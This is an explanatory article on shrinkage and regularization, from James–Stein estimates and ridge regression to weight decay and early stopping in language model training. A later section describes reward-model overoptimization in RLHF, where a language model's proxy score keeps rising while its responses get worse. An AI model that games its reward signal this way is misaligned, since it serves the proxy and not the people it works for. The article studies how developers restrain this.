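One remedy is to cap how far shrinkage can move any single estimate. A mild cap gave Clemente an estimate of .334 and reduced the total error to about 4.5. But it made Munson's estimate worse, because his poor start really was bad luck and full shrinkage had helped him. Distinguishing the two players takes outside knowledge, which the cap doesn't use. Clemente had been an exceptional hitter in earlier years, so the group average was never a sensible target for his estimate.

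Efron and Morris chose the baseball problem to illustrate the method, so its gain is not typical of all problems. They also analysed real survey data on the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. Sample sizes differed between cities, so some rates were noisier than others, and their extended formula shrank the noisier rates more. The city with the highest raw rate, 29% above expectation, also had the noisiest estimate. Shrinkage moved that estimate 88% of the way to the anchor, and the city fell to twelfth. When estimates are used to score competing options, unequal shrinkage can therefore change which option ranks first.

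### Ridge regression

Regression has the same problem of unequal noise, because data usually determine some combinations of coefficients much better than others. The textbook chapter uses records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each, to predict how far the disease progresses in a year. Two of the measurements are total cholesterol and LDL cholesterol, which is part of the total. Patients with high values of one tend to have high values of the other, so the data provide little information about what happens when one rises and the other falls.

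Least squares, the usual method, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. For these two measurements it gave −792 and +477, with standard errors of 416 and 339. The coefficients are large and opposite in sign, and they mostly cancel in any prediction.

Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, proposed minimizing the sum of squared errors plus k times the sum of squared coefficients, where k is the strength of the penalty. In the diabetes data, setting k to 0.1 changed the two coefficients to −84 and −71 and cut their standard errors to 44 and 52.

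The effect is easiest to see after rotating the coefficients into directions that the data measure independently of each other. For two inputs that rise and fall together, one direction is their sum and the other is their difference. Each direction has a squared singular value v, which measures how much the inputs vary along it across the whole sample. If b is the least-squares coefficient in a direction, choosing a instead of b raises the sum of squared errors by v(a − b)². Ridge regression therefore minimizes

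v(a − b)² + ka²

Setting the derivative, 2v(a − b) + 2ka, to zero gives

a = (v/(v + k)) b

The penalty multiplies the least-squares coefficient in each direction by v/(v + k). The penalty is the same in every direction, but it shrinks the coefficient strongly only where v is small compared with k.

If the true coefficient is α and the noise variance is s², the least-squares coefficient has variance s²/v. Multiplying the least-squares coefficient by v/(v + k) gives an estimate with variance s²v/(v + k)² and squared bias k²α²/(v + k)². Suppose a problem has two directions, with v = 100 and v = 1, both true coefficients equal to 1, and a noise variance of 4.

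| Penalty k | Fraction kept, v = 100 | Fraction kept, v = 1 | Error, v = 100 | Error, v = 1 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.040 | 4.00 | 4.04 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.039 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.049 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.260 | 0.98 | 1.24 |

At k = 4 the total error falls from 4.04 to about 0.84. The poorly measured direction accounts for 3.20 of the improvement and the well-measured one for less than 0.002. Multiplying both coefficients by a single factor, as James and Stein do, would work less well here. The best single factor, about 0.33, leaves a total error of 1.34 because it also shrinks the well-measured coefficient by two-thirds. Stopping gradient descent early on this problem would, like ridge regression, mostly shrink the coefficient in the direction with v = 1.

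Hoerl and Kennard proved that there is always a positive k that gives a lower expected total error than k = 0. As with the shrunken average, raising k slightly above 0 reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias. Differentiating the error in one direction shows that it is lowest at k = s²/α², whatever the value of v, which is 4 for both directions in the example.

The theorem does not give the best k, which depends on the unknown α. If the true coefficient in the poorly measured direction were 10 instead of 1, a penalty of 4 would raise the error there from 4 to about 64. Like Clemente's, the true value would be far from the anchor, with too little data to show it. According to the textbook chapter, ridge regression has no guarantee like the James–Stein theorem and no foolproof way to choose its penalty.

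The gain also depends on whether the analyst wants to estimate coefficients or predictions. The table shows errors in the coefficients. A mistake in a direction where the inputs hardly vary has little effect on predictions, so prediction error weights each direction by its v. With this weighting, the penalty of 4 reduces the total error from 8.0 to about 4.6, a much smaller proportional gain. For the diabetes data, the textbook chapter estimates that the added bias nearly cancels the reduced variance in prediction error, although the coefficients become far more stable.

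### The penalty as a prior belief

Bayesian statistics offers another way to derive the same estimate. Suppose that before seeing the data, the analyst believes that each coefficient came from a normal distribution centred on zero with variance τ². The log-probability of a coefficient a is then −a²/(2τ²) plus a constant. With normal noise, the log-probability of the data is minus the sum of squared errors divided by 2s², plus a constant. The most probable coefficients maximize the total of the two, which is the same as minimizing

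sum of squared errors + (s²/τ²) × sum of squared coefficients

This is ridge regression with k = s²/τ², the ratio of noise to signal. The penalty is stronger when the data are noisier or when we believe more firmly that the coefficients are small. In the two-direction example, assuming τ² = 1 gives k = 4, the best penalty.

If the belief centres on some other value m, the penalty becomes k(a − m)² and the estimate lies v/(v + k) of the way from m to b. The anchor m is the analyst's best guess before seeing the data, and a larger k means the analyst holds to that guess more firmly.

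The baseball estimate fits the same formula, except that Efron and Morris estimated the belief from the players' early averages. On their scale the noise variance is 1, and the spread of those averages implied that true abilities had a variance of about 0.26. The ratio of noise variance to ability variance is about 3.8, so the estimate keeps 1/(1 + 3.8), or 0.21, of each player's distance from the group average.

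The James–Stein theorem holds for every fixed list of true values, even those far from the anchor, because the estimator weakens the pull when the measurements lie far from the anchor. A fixed ridge penalty does not adjust in this way, so its results depend much more on how close the true values are to the anchor.

With k fixed, this penalty shrinks estimates less as data accumulate. Ten times as many examples would make v about ten times larger, so the poorly measured direction in the example would keep 10/14 of its coefficient, or 0.71, instead of 0.20. Training software for neural networks usually minimizes the average error per example instead of the sum. A fixed penalty added to the average is equivalent to a k that grows with the sample, so the analyst has to lower the penalty as data are added to get the same effect.

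### Weight decay when text is scarce

Weight decay, the usual penalty for neural networks, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to a ridge penalty anchored at zero. In AdamW, the standard training method for language models, the shrinking is a separate step, and the equivalence is only approximate.

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually train them on each piece of text once, with a weight decay of about 0.1. But computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so it is attractive to train larger models and repeat the text several times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train a model when text is limited and computing power is not. They used 200 million tokens of web text and measured loss,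 which is higher the worse a model predicts held-out text.

With standard weight decay, loss began to rise after too many passes over the text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of passes.

| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes over the text | Weight decay |
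|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

The two largest models needed about 30 times the standard weight decay. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew, as Nakkiran and colleagues had found for tuned penalties in regression. Kim and colleagues estimate that loss would level off at 3.43 for very large models, compared with 3.75 for the best result without the stronger weight decay. Reaching 3.43 with the standard recipe would take about 2.29 times as much text. That figure relies on extrapolation, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained already matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 2.09 times as much text.

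AdamW normally shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, so the weight decay setting is not the same as k in ridge regression. At the peak learning rate, the weights shrink by 0.24% per step for the smallest model in the table and 0.32% for the largest. This shrinkage is only a third stronger for the largest model, although its weight decay setting is four times as high.

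Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several models trained on the same text with different random starting points and data orders. Each model in a group worked best with about half the weight decay and twice the passes of a model used alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that models that overfit more may learn different features of the text. The result also fits the bias-variance identity, since averaging removes some of the variance and leaves less for weight decay to remove. Using larger models in larger groups lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

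In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary language model with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. Strong weight decay, tuned with the other settings, cut its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, had seemed better suited to scarce data, with a loss of 3.60 against the ordinary model's 3.88. With strong weight decay on both, the two types performed about equally well, so most of the apparent advantage came from regularizing the ordinary model too weakly.

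Xu and colleagues found that hiding tokens at random still helped a little when training ordinary models with strong weight decay. The improvement in loss grew from about 0.006 for their smallest model to 0.03 for their largest. They estimate that hiding tokens helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) suggests that smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) also help regularize training on repeated data, because they make the steps noisier.

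Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models to measure the cost of repetition. In the simplest version of their formula, overfitting adds this amount to the loss:

P × (extra passes) × (parameters / unique tokens)

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the coefficient P by about 70%. The results also imply that stronger weight decay is not always better, since the higher setting outperforms the standard one only above a certain computing budget.

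The best shrinkage strength falls as the amount of data grows, as the ridge formula suggests. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models trained with fewer repetitions of their text needed less weight decay, while one with 30 million parameters needed as much as 1.6 after many passes. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the best values were between 0.5 and 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and lower for models trained on more.

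Like the double descent curves, these losses combine bias and variance. They are only a proxy for how useful a model is, so Kim and colleagues ran three question-answering benchmarks after choosing their best methods. Models with lower loss also made fewer errors on the benchmarks.

Weight decay did not help when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text, even though they limited the text to 4 billion tokens. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) likewise found only a small and noisy benefit from tuning weight decay in fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Weight decay may help so little in these cases because it pulls the weights toward zero, which erases some of what the model learned from earlier text. Zero is a reasonable guess for a model that starts from random weights, but anchoring a trained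 model to its existing weights would avoid this loss.

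## Early stopping: ending the fit before it is complete

Early stopping keeps a trained model close to its existing weights without adding a penalty. Training moves the weights step by step from their starting values toward the values that fit the new data best, so ending it partway leaves them in between. Taking fewer steps keeps them closer to the starting values. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces the idea to applied mathematics in the 1970s and to neural networks in 1989.

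### Which directions the fit learns first

In least squares, after the same rotation as for ridge regression, gradient descent works on each direction separately. Let b be the least-squares coefficient in a direction, w its current value, and v the measure of how much the inputs vary along it. One step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors changes w by ηv(b − w), where η is the step size. Each step therefore closes a fraction ηv of the remaining gap. Starting from zero, the coefficient after t steps is

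w = (1 − (1 − ηv)^t) b

The step size has to be small enough that ηv is at most 1 in every direction, or the fit overshoots.

In the two-direction problem from the ridge example, v is 100 in the well-measured direction and 1 in the other, both true coefficients are 1, and the noise variance is 4. With a step size of 0.005, the first step closes half the gap in the well-measured direction and 0.5% in the other.

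| Steps | Fraction learned, v = 100 | Fraction learned, v = 1 | Error, v = 100 | Error, v = 1 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.260 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.040 | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 3.95 | 3.99 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.040 | 4.00 | 4.04 |

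By step 10 the fit includes almost all of the well-measured coefficient, and later steps only add more of the noisy one. At 50 steps it includes about 0.22 of the noisy coefficient, compared with 0.20 under the best ridge penalty, and the total error is again about 0.84.

If the fit starts from another value m, it moves the same fraction of the way from m to b. A briefly trained linear model therefore stays close to its starting point in directions that the new data measure poorly.

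Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, describe the tradeoff using two paths with the same starting point. Gradient descent would follow the first path if it had unlimited data, and would reach the correct function. It follows the second path on the actual sample, and usually ends at a function that fits the noise. Early in training, the paths are close together but far from the correct function. Later, the first path is near the correct function, and the second has moved away from the first. The distance remaining on the first path is the bias, and the gap between the paths comes from variance.

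### Matching a penalty to a stopping time

When v is small, a stopped fit keeps about ηtv of the least-squares coefficient, and ridge regression keeps about v/k. The two are equal if

k = 1/(ηt)

For 50 steps of size 0.005, this gives k = 4, which was the best penalty in the ridge example. Doubling the number of steps is roughly equivalent to halving the penalty.

The match is only approximate for larger v. Where v equals k, ridge regression keeps 0.50 of the coefficient and a stopped fit keeps about 0.63. Ali and colleagues bounded the effect of this difference when the steps are very small. In every direction, the stopped fit keeps at least as much of the coefficient as the matching ridge fit, so its squared bias is no larger. It keeps at most 1.2985 times as much, so its variance is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times as large. The total error in the coefficients is therefore at most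 1.69 times that of ridge regression, whatever the true coefficients and the stopping time. For predictions on new inputs, they proved the same limit only on average over many possible sets of true coefficients.

They also compared the two methods, each at its best setting. If the true coefficients vary around zero by the same amount in every direction, the average error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression. The ratio cannot fall below 1 because the ridge penalty follows from assuming this equal spread. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 coefficients, the ratio was 1.0036.

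When that assumption is wrong, early stopping can do better. A stopped fit is the same as a ridge fit with a separate penalty for each direction:

v/((1 − ηv)^(−t) − 1)

After 50 steps in the example, this penalty is about 3.5 for the poorly measured direction and nearly zero for the well-measured one. Suppose the true coefficient in the well-measured direction were 10 instead of 1. Ridge regression with k = 4 would remove about 4% of it, raising the total error to 0.98. Retuning k would reduce the error only to about 0.93, while the stopped fit would still have an error of 0.84. In Bayesian terms, stopping early corresponds to a prior belief that the directions with the most variation in the inputs also have the largest coefficients.

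Yao and colleagues describe a related advantage for estimating smooth functions. The error bounds known for ridge regression at the time stopped improving once the true function was smooth enough, and they fell no faster than n^(−1/3) for n examples. Yao and colleagues' bound for early stopping kept improving with smoothness, approaching a rate of n^(−1/2).

### Choosing when to stop

Like the best ridge penalty, the best number of steps depends on the unknown true coefficients. Practitioners usually measure the error on held-out data at regular intervals during training and keep the version with the lowest error. A single training run produces a model for every possible stopping time, whereas ridge regression must be solved again for each penalty.

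Early stopping requires few assumptions. The held-out examples must come from the same source as the cases of interest, and there must be enough of them to show where held-out error is lowest. This error often fluctuates during training, so stopping at the first rise can end the fit too soon. Analysts can avoid this by training for longer and then returning to the version with the lowest held-out error. The main drawback is that the held-out examples do not contribute to the fit.

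Other rules calculate the stopping time without holding anything out. In the rule from Yao and colleagues, the limit on the error from variance grows in proportion to t/√n, and the limit on the bias falls in proportion to t^(−r), where r describes how smooth the true function is. Setting these two rates equal gives

t = n^(1/(2r + 2))

With r = 1, the rule stops after 10 steps on 10,000 examples and after 32 on a million, so the regularization weakens as the data grow, as it should. But the analyst has to know r. With r = 0.5, the rule would stop after 22 steps on 10,000 examples instead of 10. It also stops after the same number of steps whether the data are noisy or clean. The rule is better suited to showing how the stopping time should grow with the sample size than to choosing a stopping time for a particular problem.

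Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, give a rule that takes the inputs and the noise into account. Let T be the sum of all the step sizes so far, s² the noise variance, and λ the variation of the inputs along a direction, averaged over the examples. Training stops just before

(s²/n) × (sum over directions of min(1, Tλ)) > 1/(4e²T)

where e is about 2.718. The sum roughly counts the directions that the fit has learned. A direction counts as 1 once the fit has had time to learn it and as nearly 0 if learning has barely begun. The left side therefore tracks the variance, which grows during training. The right side is proportional to an upper limit on the squared bias, which falls.

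That limit holds only if the true function belongs to a class of smooth functions the analyst chose in advance. The rule also assumes that the noise averages to zero, and the analyst has to estimate the noise variance from the data.

Raskutti and colleagues compared their rule with two others on simulated data, using between 10 and 300 examples and 10,000 trials at each sample size. One of the others held out half the data, and the other used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which adds a penalty to the training error for the directions learned so far. This penalty resembles the capacity penalty in structural risk minimization, but it depends on the noise variance and on how far the fit has gone. With more than 50 examples, their rule had the lowest error.

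The comparison favours the new rule in two ways. Holding out half the data leaves much less for fitting, and many analysts would hold out less. The simulated function also belonged to the assumed class. Raskutti and colleagues say it is unclear how well their rule would work otherwise, and the other two might be more robust. Holding out data is therefore the safer choice when the analyst has plenty of examples and knows little about the true function.

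### Repeated passes in neural networks

In a linear model, the inputs determine the directions and the order in which gradient descent learns them, but in a neural network the directions depend on the current weights, so they can change during training. A network with random initial weights and one already trained on other text can therefore learn different things in their first steps on the same data.

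The optimizer (the method that turns gradients into steps) also affects what a model learns early. In the two-direction problem, an optimizer that divided each step by v would learn both coefficients at the same rate. Stopping early would then shrink both by the same factor, and in the ridge example the best single factor left a total error of 1.34. AdamW partly does this by dividing each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. The formula linking stopping time to a ridge penalty is therefore not a reliable guide for language models, and developers usually rely on held-out loss instead.

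In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters for 100 passes over 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the data usually recommended for a model of that size. Held-out loss reached its lowest point, 4.015, after 16 passes, then rose over the remaining 84.

They then altered the training text so that the model rarely saw exactly the same task twice. The changes included replacing some input tokens with random ones, reversing half of the texts, and sometimes training the model to predict a token up to five places ahead instead of the next one. They always measured held-out loss on ordinary next-token prediction.

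| Change to the training text | Lowest held-out loss | Passes at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Half of texts backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Some predictions further ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| All three, with 5% random tokens | 3.805 | 68 |
| All three, with 15% random tokens | 3.879 | 292 |

Each of these changes restrains the fit, so the model can train for longer before it overfits. However, a later stopping time does not always mean a lower loss. With all three changes, raising the share of random tokens from 5% to 15% moved the best stopping time from 68 passes to 292 but increased the loss. In another run, the model predicted each of the next five positions equally often. Its best stopping time was 32 passes, twice as late as for the unaltered text, but the loss was no lower.

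These changes would probably help a well-regularized model less than the improvement from 4.015 to 3.805 suggests. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, far below the values that Kim and colleagues found best, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that hiding tokens adds little once weight decay is strong.

Weight decay and early stopping can partly replace each other. In the two-direction problem, an analyst who uses the best ridge penalty can run gradient descent to the end without overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues found the same tendency in language models, where their formula correctly predicted that models with stronger weight decay should train for more passes.

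The best stopping time also depends on the training task. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that billion-parameter diffusion models showed little overfitting after 96 passes over a billion tokens, even without weight decay. Each pass hides different tokens, so the task keeps changing. A stopping time that works for one kind of model can therefore be much too early for another, even on the same text.

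### When held-out error measures something else

Held-out error identifies the best stopping point only for the quantity the held-out labels record. If unlimited data in the two-direction problem would give 1 for the poorly measured coefficient, but the value the analyst wants is 3, held-out error would still be lowest after about 45 steps. Error measured against the coefficient of 3 would be lowest after about 183 steps.

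Language model developers face this problem when they use held-out loss as a proxy for performance on tasks. Chen and colleagues tested seven altered models, and all had higher average accuracy on five benchmarks than the ordinary model. But the model with the lowest loss (3.792, after a final stage of training) scored 42.9%, while one with a loss of 3.870 scored 43.3%. Benchmark scores are noisy for models this small, so the difference may be due to chance.

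The mismatch is much larger in fine-tuning for reasoning. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on long worked solutions written by other models, then tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. With training fixed at 51,200 steps, Olmo3-7B answered 17% of questions correctly after one pass over 51,200 solutions and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 solutions. Accuracy improved with repetition even as the loss on held-out solutions rose.

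That comparison changes both the amount of data and the number of passes, but longer training also helped when the data stayed the same. In a separate experiment with 1,600 mathematical solutions, accuracy was 22.1% after 4 passes and 35.5% after 16.

The held-out loss in these experiments measures how well the model predicts the exact wording of someone else's solution, while the goal is a correct final answer. Part of the difference comes from whether the model finishes its answer, since an unfinished answer cannot be correct. Models finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit after one pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. Together, these results suggest that repetition mainly taught the models to finish long solutions, although Kopiczko and colleagues do not claim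 to have found the cause.

One suggestion is to stop training when the model correctly predicts almost every token in its training data. This worked for Olmo3-7B, whose accuracy stayed between 38% and 39% from 16 passes to 128. It would have been slightly late for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, which scored 29.1% after 8 passes, when it correctly predicted 96.1% of training tokens. After 16 passes it predicted 99.9% of them, but its score had fallen to 25.7%, and after 128 passes it was 12.4%. A more direct method is to hold out some problems with known answers and stop when the model solves the most of them.

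## Restraining the optimization of a proxy: when it is the same trade

Developers also restrain optimization when they train a language model to score well on a proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts which responses people would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for the goal, which is to produce responses that people actually prefer.

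If this training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Developers usually guard against it by stopping early or penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. These remedies resemble those for overfitting, but they work for the same reason only if the proxy has the right kind of error.

### Overfitting and Goodhart's law

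Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Some machine learning researchers regard overfitting as an example of it, including Gao, Schulman and Hilton in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) takes the same view. In overfitting, the proxy is the error on the training examples, and the goal is a low error on new ones. Past a certain point, further training lowers the training error but often raises the error on new examples.

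Penalties, early stopping, added noise and more representative data all reduce overfitting. Similar measures might help wherever people optimize a proxy, if the problem there has the same cause. For instance, unannounced tests add noise that makes cramming less useful.

The usual reply is that Goodhart's law is broader than overfitting. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training accuracy and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different examples. In overoptimization, the model gets better at earning the proxy score, but the score doesn't quite measure the intended goal. Overfitting is thus mainly a problem of variance, while Goodhart's law also covers error in the target itself.

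Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and the example can be extended to the others:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score also selects for noise. The tallest candidates are better players on average, but not by as much as their height suggests.
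- Extremal: optimization reaches a range where the usual relationship breaks down. Extra height helps among ordinary players, but someone of record height may have a medical condition that makes running difficult.
- Causal: an action changes the proxy without changing the goal. Thick-soled shoes increase a player's measured height but not his ability.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own respond to the proxy. Players who want to be drafted exaggerate their height.

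Fitting a rule to a fixed set of examples does not change the examples, and nobody is trying to mislead the analyst. The comparison with overfitting is therefore most useful for regressional and extremal failures.

### Matching the forms of restraint

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the probabilities the model gives to possible responses. The reference policy, which serves as the anchor, is the model before optimization.

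Allowing only some policies corresponds to choosing a smaller class of rules in structural risk minimization. For example, a developer could restrict the model to a list of approved responses.

A KL penalty corresponds to shrinkage. The KL divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from the reference policy π₀:

KL = sum over responses y of π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat. If r(y) is the score of response y, training with a penalty of strength k maximizes

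average score − k × KL

Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/k)

Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B a probability of 0.1, and B scores one point higher. With k = 1, the probability of B rises only to 0.23. With k = 0.25 it rises to 0.86, and without a penalty it would rise to 1. The formula can also be read as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the scores as the evidence.

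In one simple case, the match with ridge regression is exact. If a policy outputs a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and fixed variance v, and the reference policy has mean m₀ and the same variance, the KL divergence is (m − m₀)²/(2v), which is a penalty on the squared distance from m₀.

Taking fewer training steps corresponds to early stopping, and so does drawing fewer samples in a method called best-of-n. In best-of-n, the reference policy produces n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 there is no optimization. As n increases, the choice depends more on the score and moves further from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of

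ln n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. OpenAI reports in a post that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs a very large n to reach 10 nats because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

### Error that grows with distance

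Restraint reduces overfitting in least squares because the training error becomes a less reliable guide as the coefficients move away from the anchor. Suppose the outcomes are y = Xw* + e, where X contains the inputs, w* the true coefficients, and e independent noise with standard deviation s. For coefficients w and n examples, the average squared error is

(1/n)|y − Xw|² = (1/n)|X(w* − w)|² + (2/n)e·X(w* − w) + (1/n)|e|²

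The only random part that depends on w is −(2/n)e·Xw. Its standard deviation is

(2s/n)|Xw|

This is zero when all the coefficients are zero and grows in proportion to the size of the predictions. If the anchor is another set of coefficients m, the random part of the comparison between w and m has the same formula, with w − m in place of w.

In the two-direction problem from the ridge example, s is 2. Moving the well-measured coefficient from 0 to its true value of 1 lowers the expected sum of squared errors by 100, and the noise in that reduction has a standard deviation of 40. For the poorly measured coefficient, the expected reduction is 1 and the standard deviation is 4. A low training error is therefore weak evidence about whether that coefficient should be 1, 0 or −1, and the penalty keeps it near the anchor.

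Restraining the optimization of a proxy makes the same trade if the proxy's random error grows with distance from the anchor. Staying close to the anchor rules out some options that may be better, but the scores of the remaining options depend less on luck.

Learning from logged decisions meets this condition. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, consider systems such as ad placement, where the log includes how users responded to the ad they saw but not how they would have responded to a different one. To estimate how well a new policy would have done, an analyst can weight each record by the new policy's probability of making the logged choice, divided by the old policy's.

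Suppose the old policy showed ad A 99% of the time and ad B 1% of the time, and users click on either ad 10% of the time. With 10,000 records, the estimated click rate for repeating the old policy has a standard error of 0.003. The estimate for a policy that shows B 2% of the time is almost as precise. But for a policy that always shows B, only about 100 records count, each with a weight of 100, and the standard error is 0.032. If the analyst compares many policies this different from the old one, some will look excellent by luck.

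One remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 10, the estimate for always showing B would average 1% instead of 10%, and its standard error would fall to 0.003. The cap adds bias to reduce variance. It also makes policies far from the old one look worse than they are, which keeps the chosen policy closer to the old one.

Swaminathan and Joachims add a penalty proportional to the standard error of each policy's estimate. For a given policy, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so it weakens as data accumulate. They present the method as a counterpart to structural risk minimization, since both choose the option with the best guaranteed performance. The strength of the penalty needs tuning. If it is much too strong, the method can select a policy that avoids every logged choice, because that policy's estimate has zero measured variance.

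They tested the penalty on four datasets in which each example needed several labels. The old policy was a model trained on 5% of the examples, and the log recorded how many of its labels were wrong but not which ones. This table shows the average number of wrong labels on new examples, using the version of each method that processes all the data at once.

| Data | Old policy | Capped weights only | Capped weights and penalty |
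|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 |

The penalty reduced errors on all four datasets, by 22% on TMC but by less than 1% on LYRL. A model trained on the correct labels did much better than any of these models, with 1.189 wrong labels on TMC, so the penalty achieved only part of the improvement that correct labels would have provided.

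Unlimited data would not always close that gap. If the old policy never showed a certain ad, no number of its records would reveal how users respond to that ad. Swaminathan and Joachims note that the learned policy can then remain worse than the best possible one, however large the log becomes.

Planning with an estimated model of the world involves the same trade. A planner usually gives less weight to later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps and a factor of 0.9 gives 10. A reward 50 steps ahead keeps 61% of its value with the longer horizon and 0.5% with the shorter one.

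Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a planner that has to estimate its model from data can find a better policy by using a shorter horizon than the true problem has. If the planner knows the immediate rewards and looks only one step ahead, it does not need to predict where its actions lead, so errors in those predictions cannot affect its choice. A longer horizon makes the choice depend more on the estimated model, and more policies could mistakenly be ranked best. A shorter horizon therefore works like a smaller class of rules. It adds bias because the planner undervalues later rewards.

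The same restraint can be written as shrinkage. Using a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 has the same effect as keeping 0.99 and multiplying every estimated transition probability by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. This amounts to planning as if each step had a 9% chance of ending the process with no further reward. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) expresses several forms of restraint this way, as a weighted average of the estimated transitions and a fixed alternative. Amit, Meir and Ciosek proved in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that, for several learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty.

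In experiments, *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found the expected U-shaped tradeoff for shorter horizons, for simpler policies and for adding random actions. As *POMRL* (2022) explains, the part of the planning error that comes from estimating the model disappears with unlimited data, so the best horizon gets longer as data accumulate.

### When shrinkage corrects only the forecast

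If the error is equally large for every option, restraint does not improve the choice. Suppose an analyst scores several projects and picks the one with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen project will on average turn out worse than its score, even if every score is unbiased, because the highest score is likely to belong to a project whose error is positive.

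*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that when options have the same true value and independent normal errors, the average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about 2 with thirty. The disappointment is smaller when the true values differ. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures for that case in 2007, but the pattern still holds.

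Their remedy is the same Bayesian shrinkage as in the baseball estimates. If true values vary around 0 with variance 4, and a score has noise variance v, the best forecast of the option's true value is

4/(4 + v) × score

With equal noise, the same factor applies to every option. If v is 4, scores of 6 and 4 become forecasts of 3 and 2. The analyst should expect less from the top option but still choose it.

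More optimization then always improves results on the goal, even though the proxy becomes more misleading. The next table shows best-of-n when the true values and the noise each have a variance of 1.

| Options compared | Average score of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

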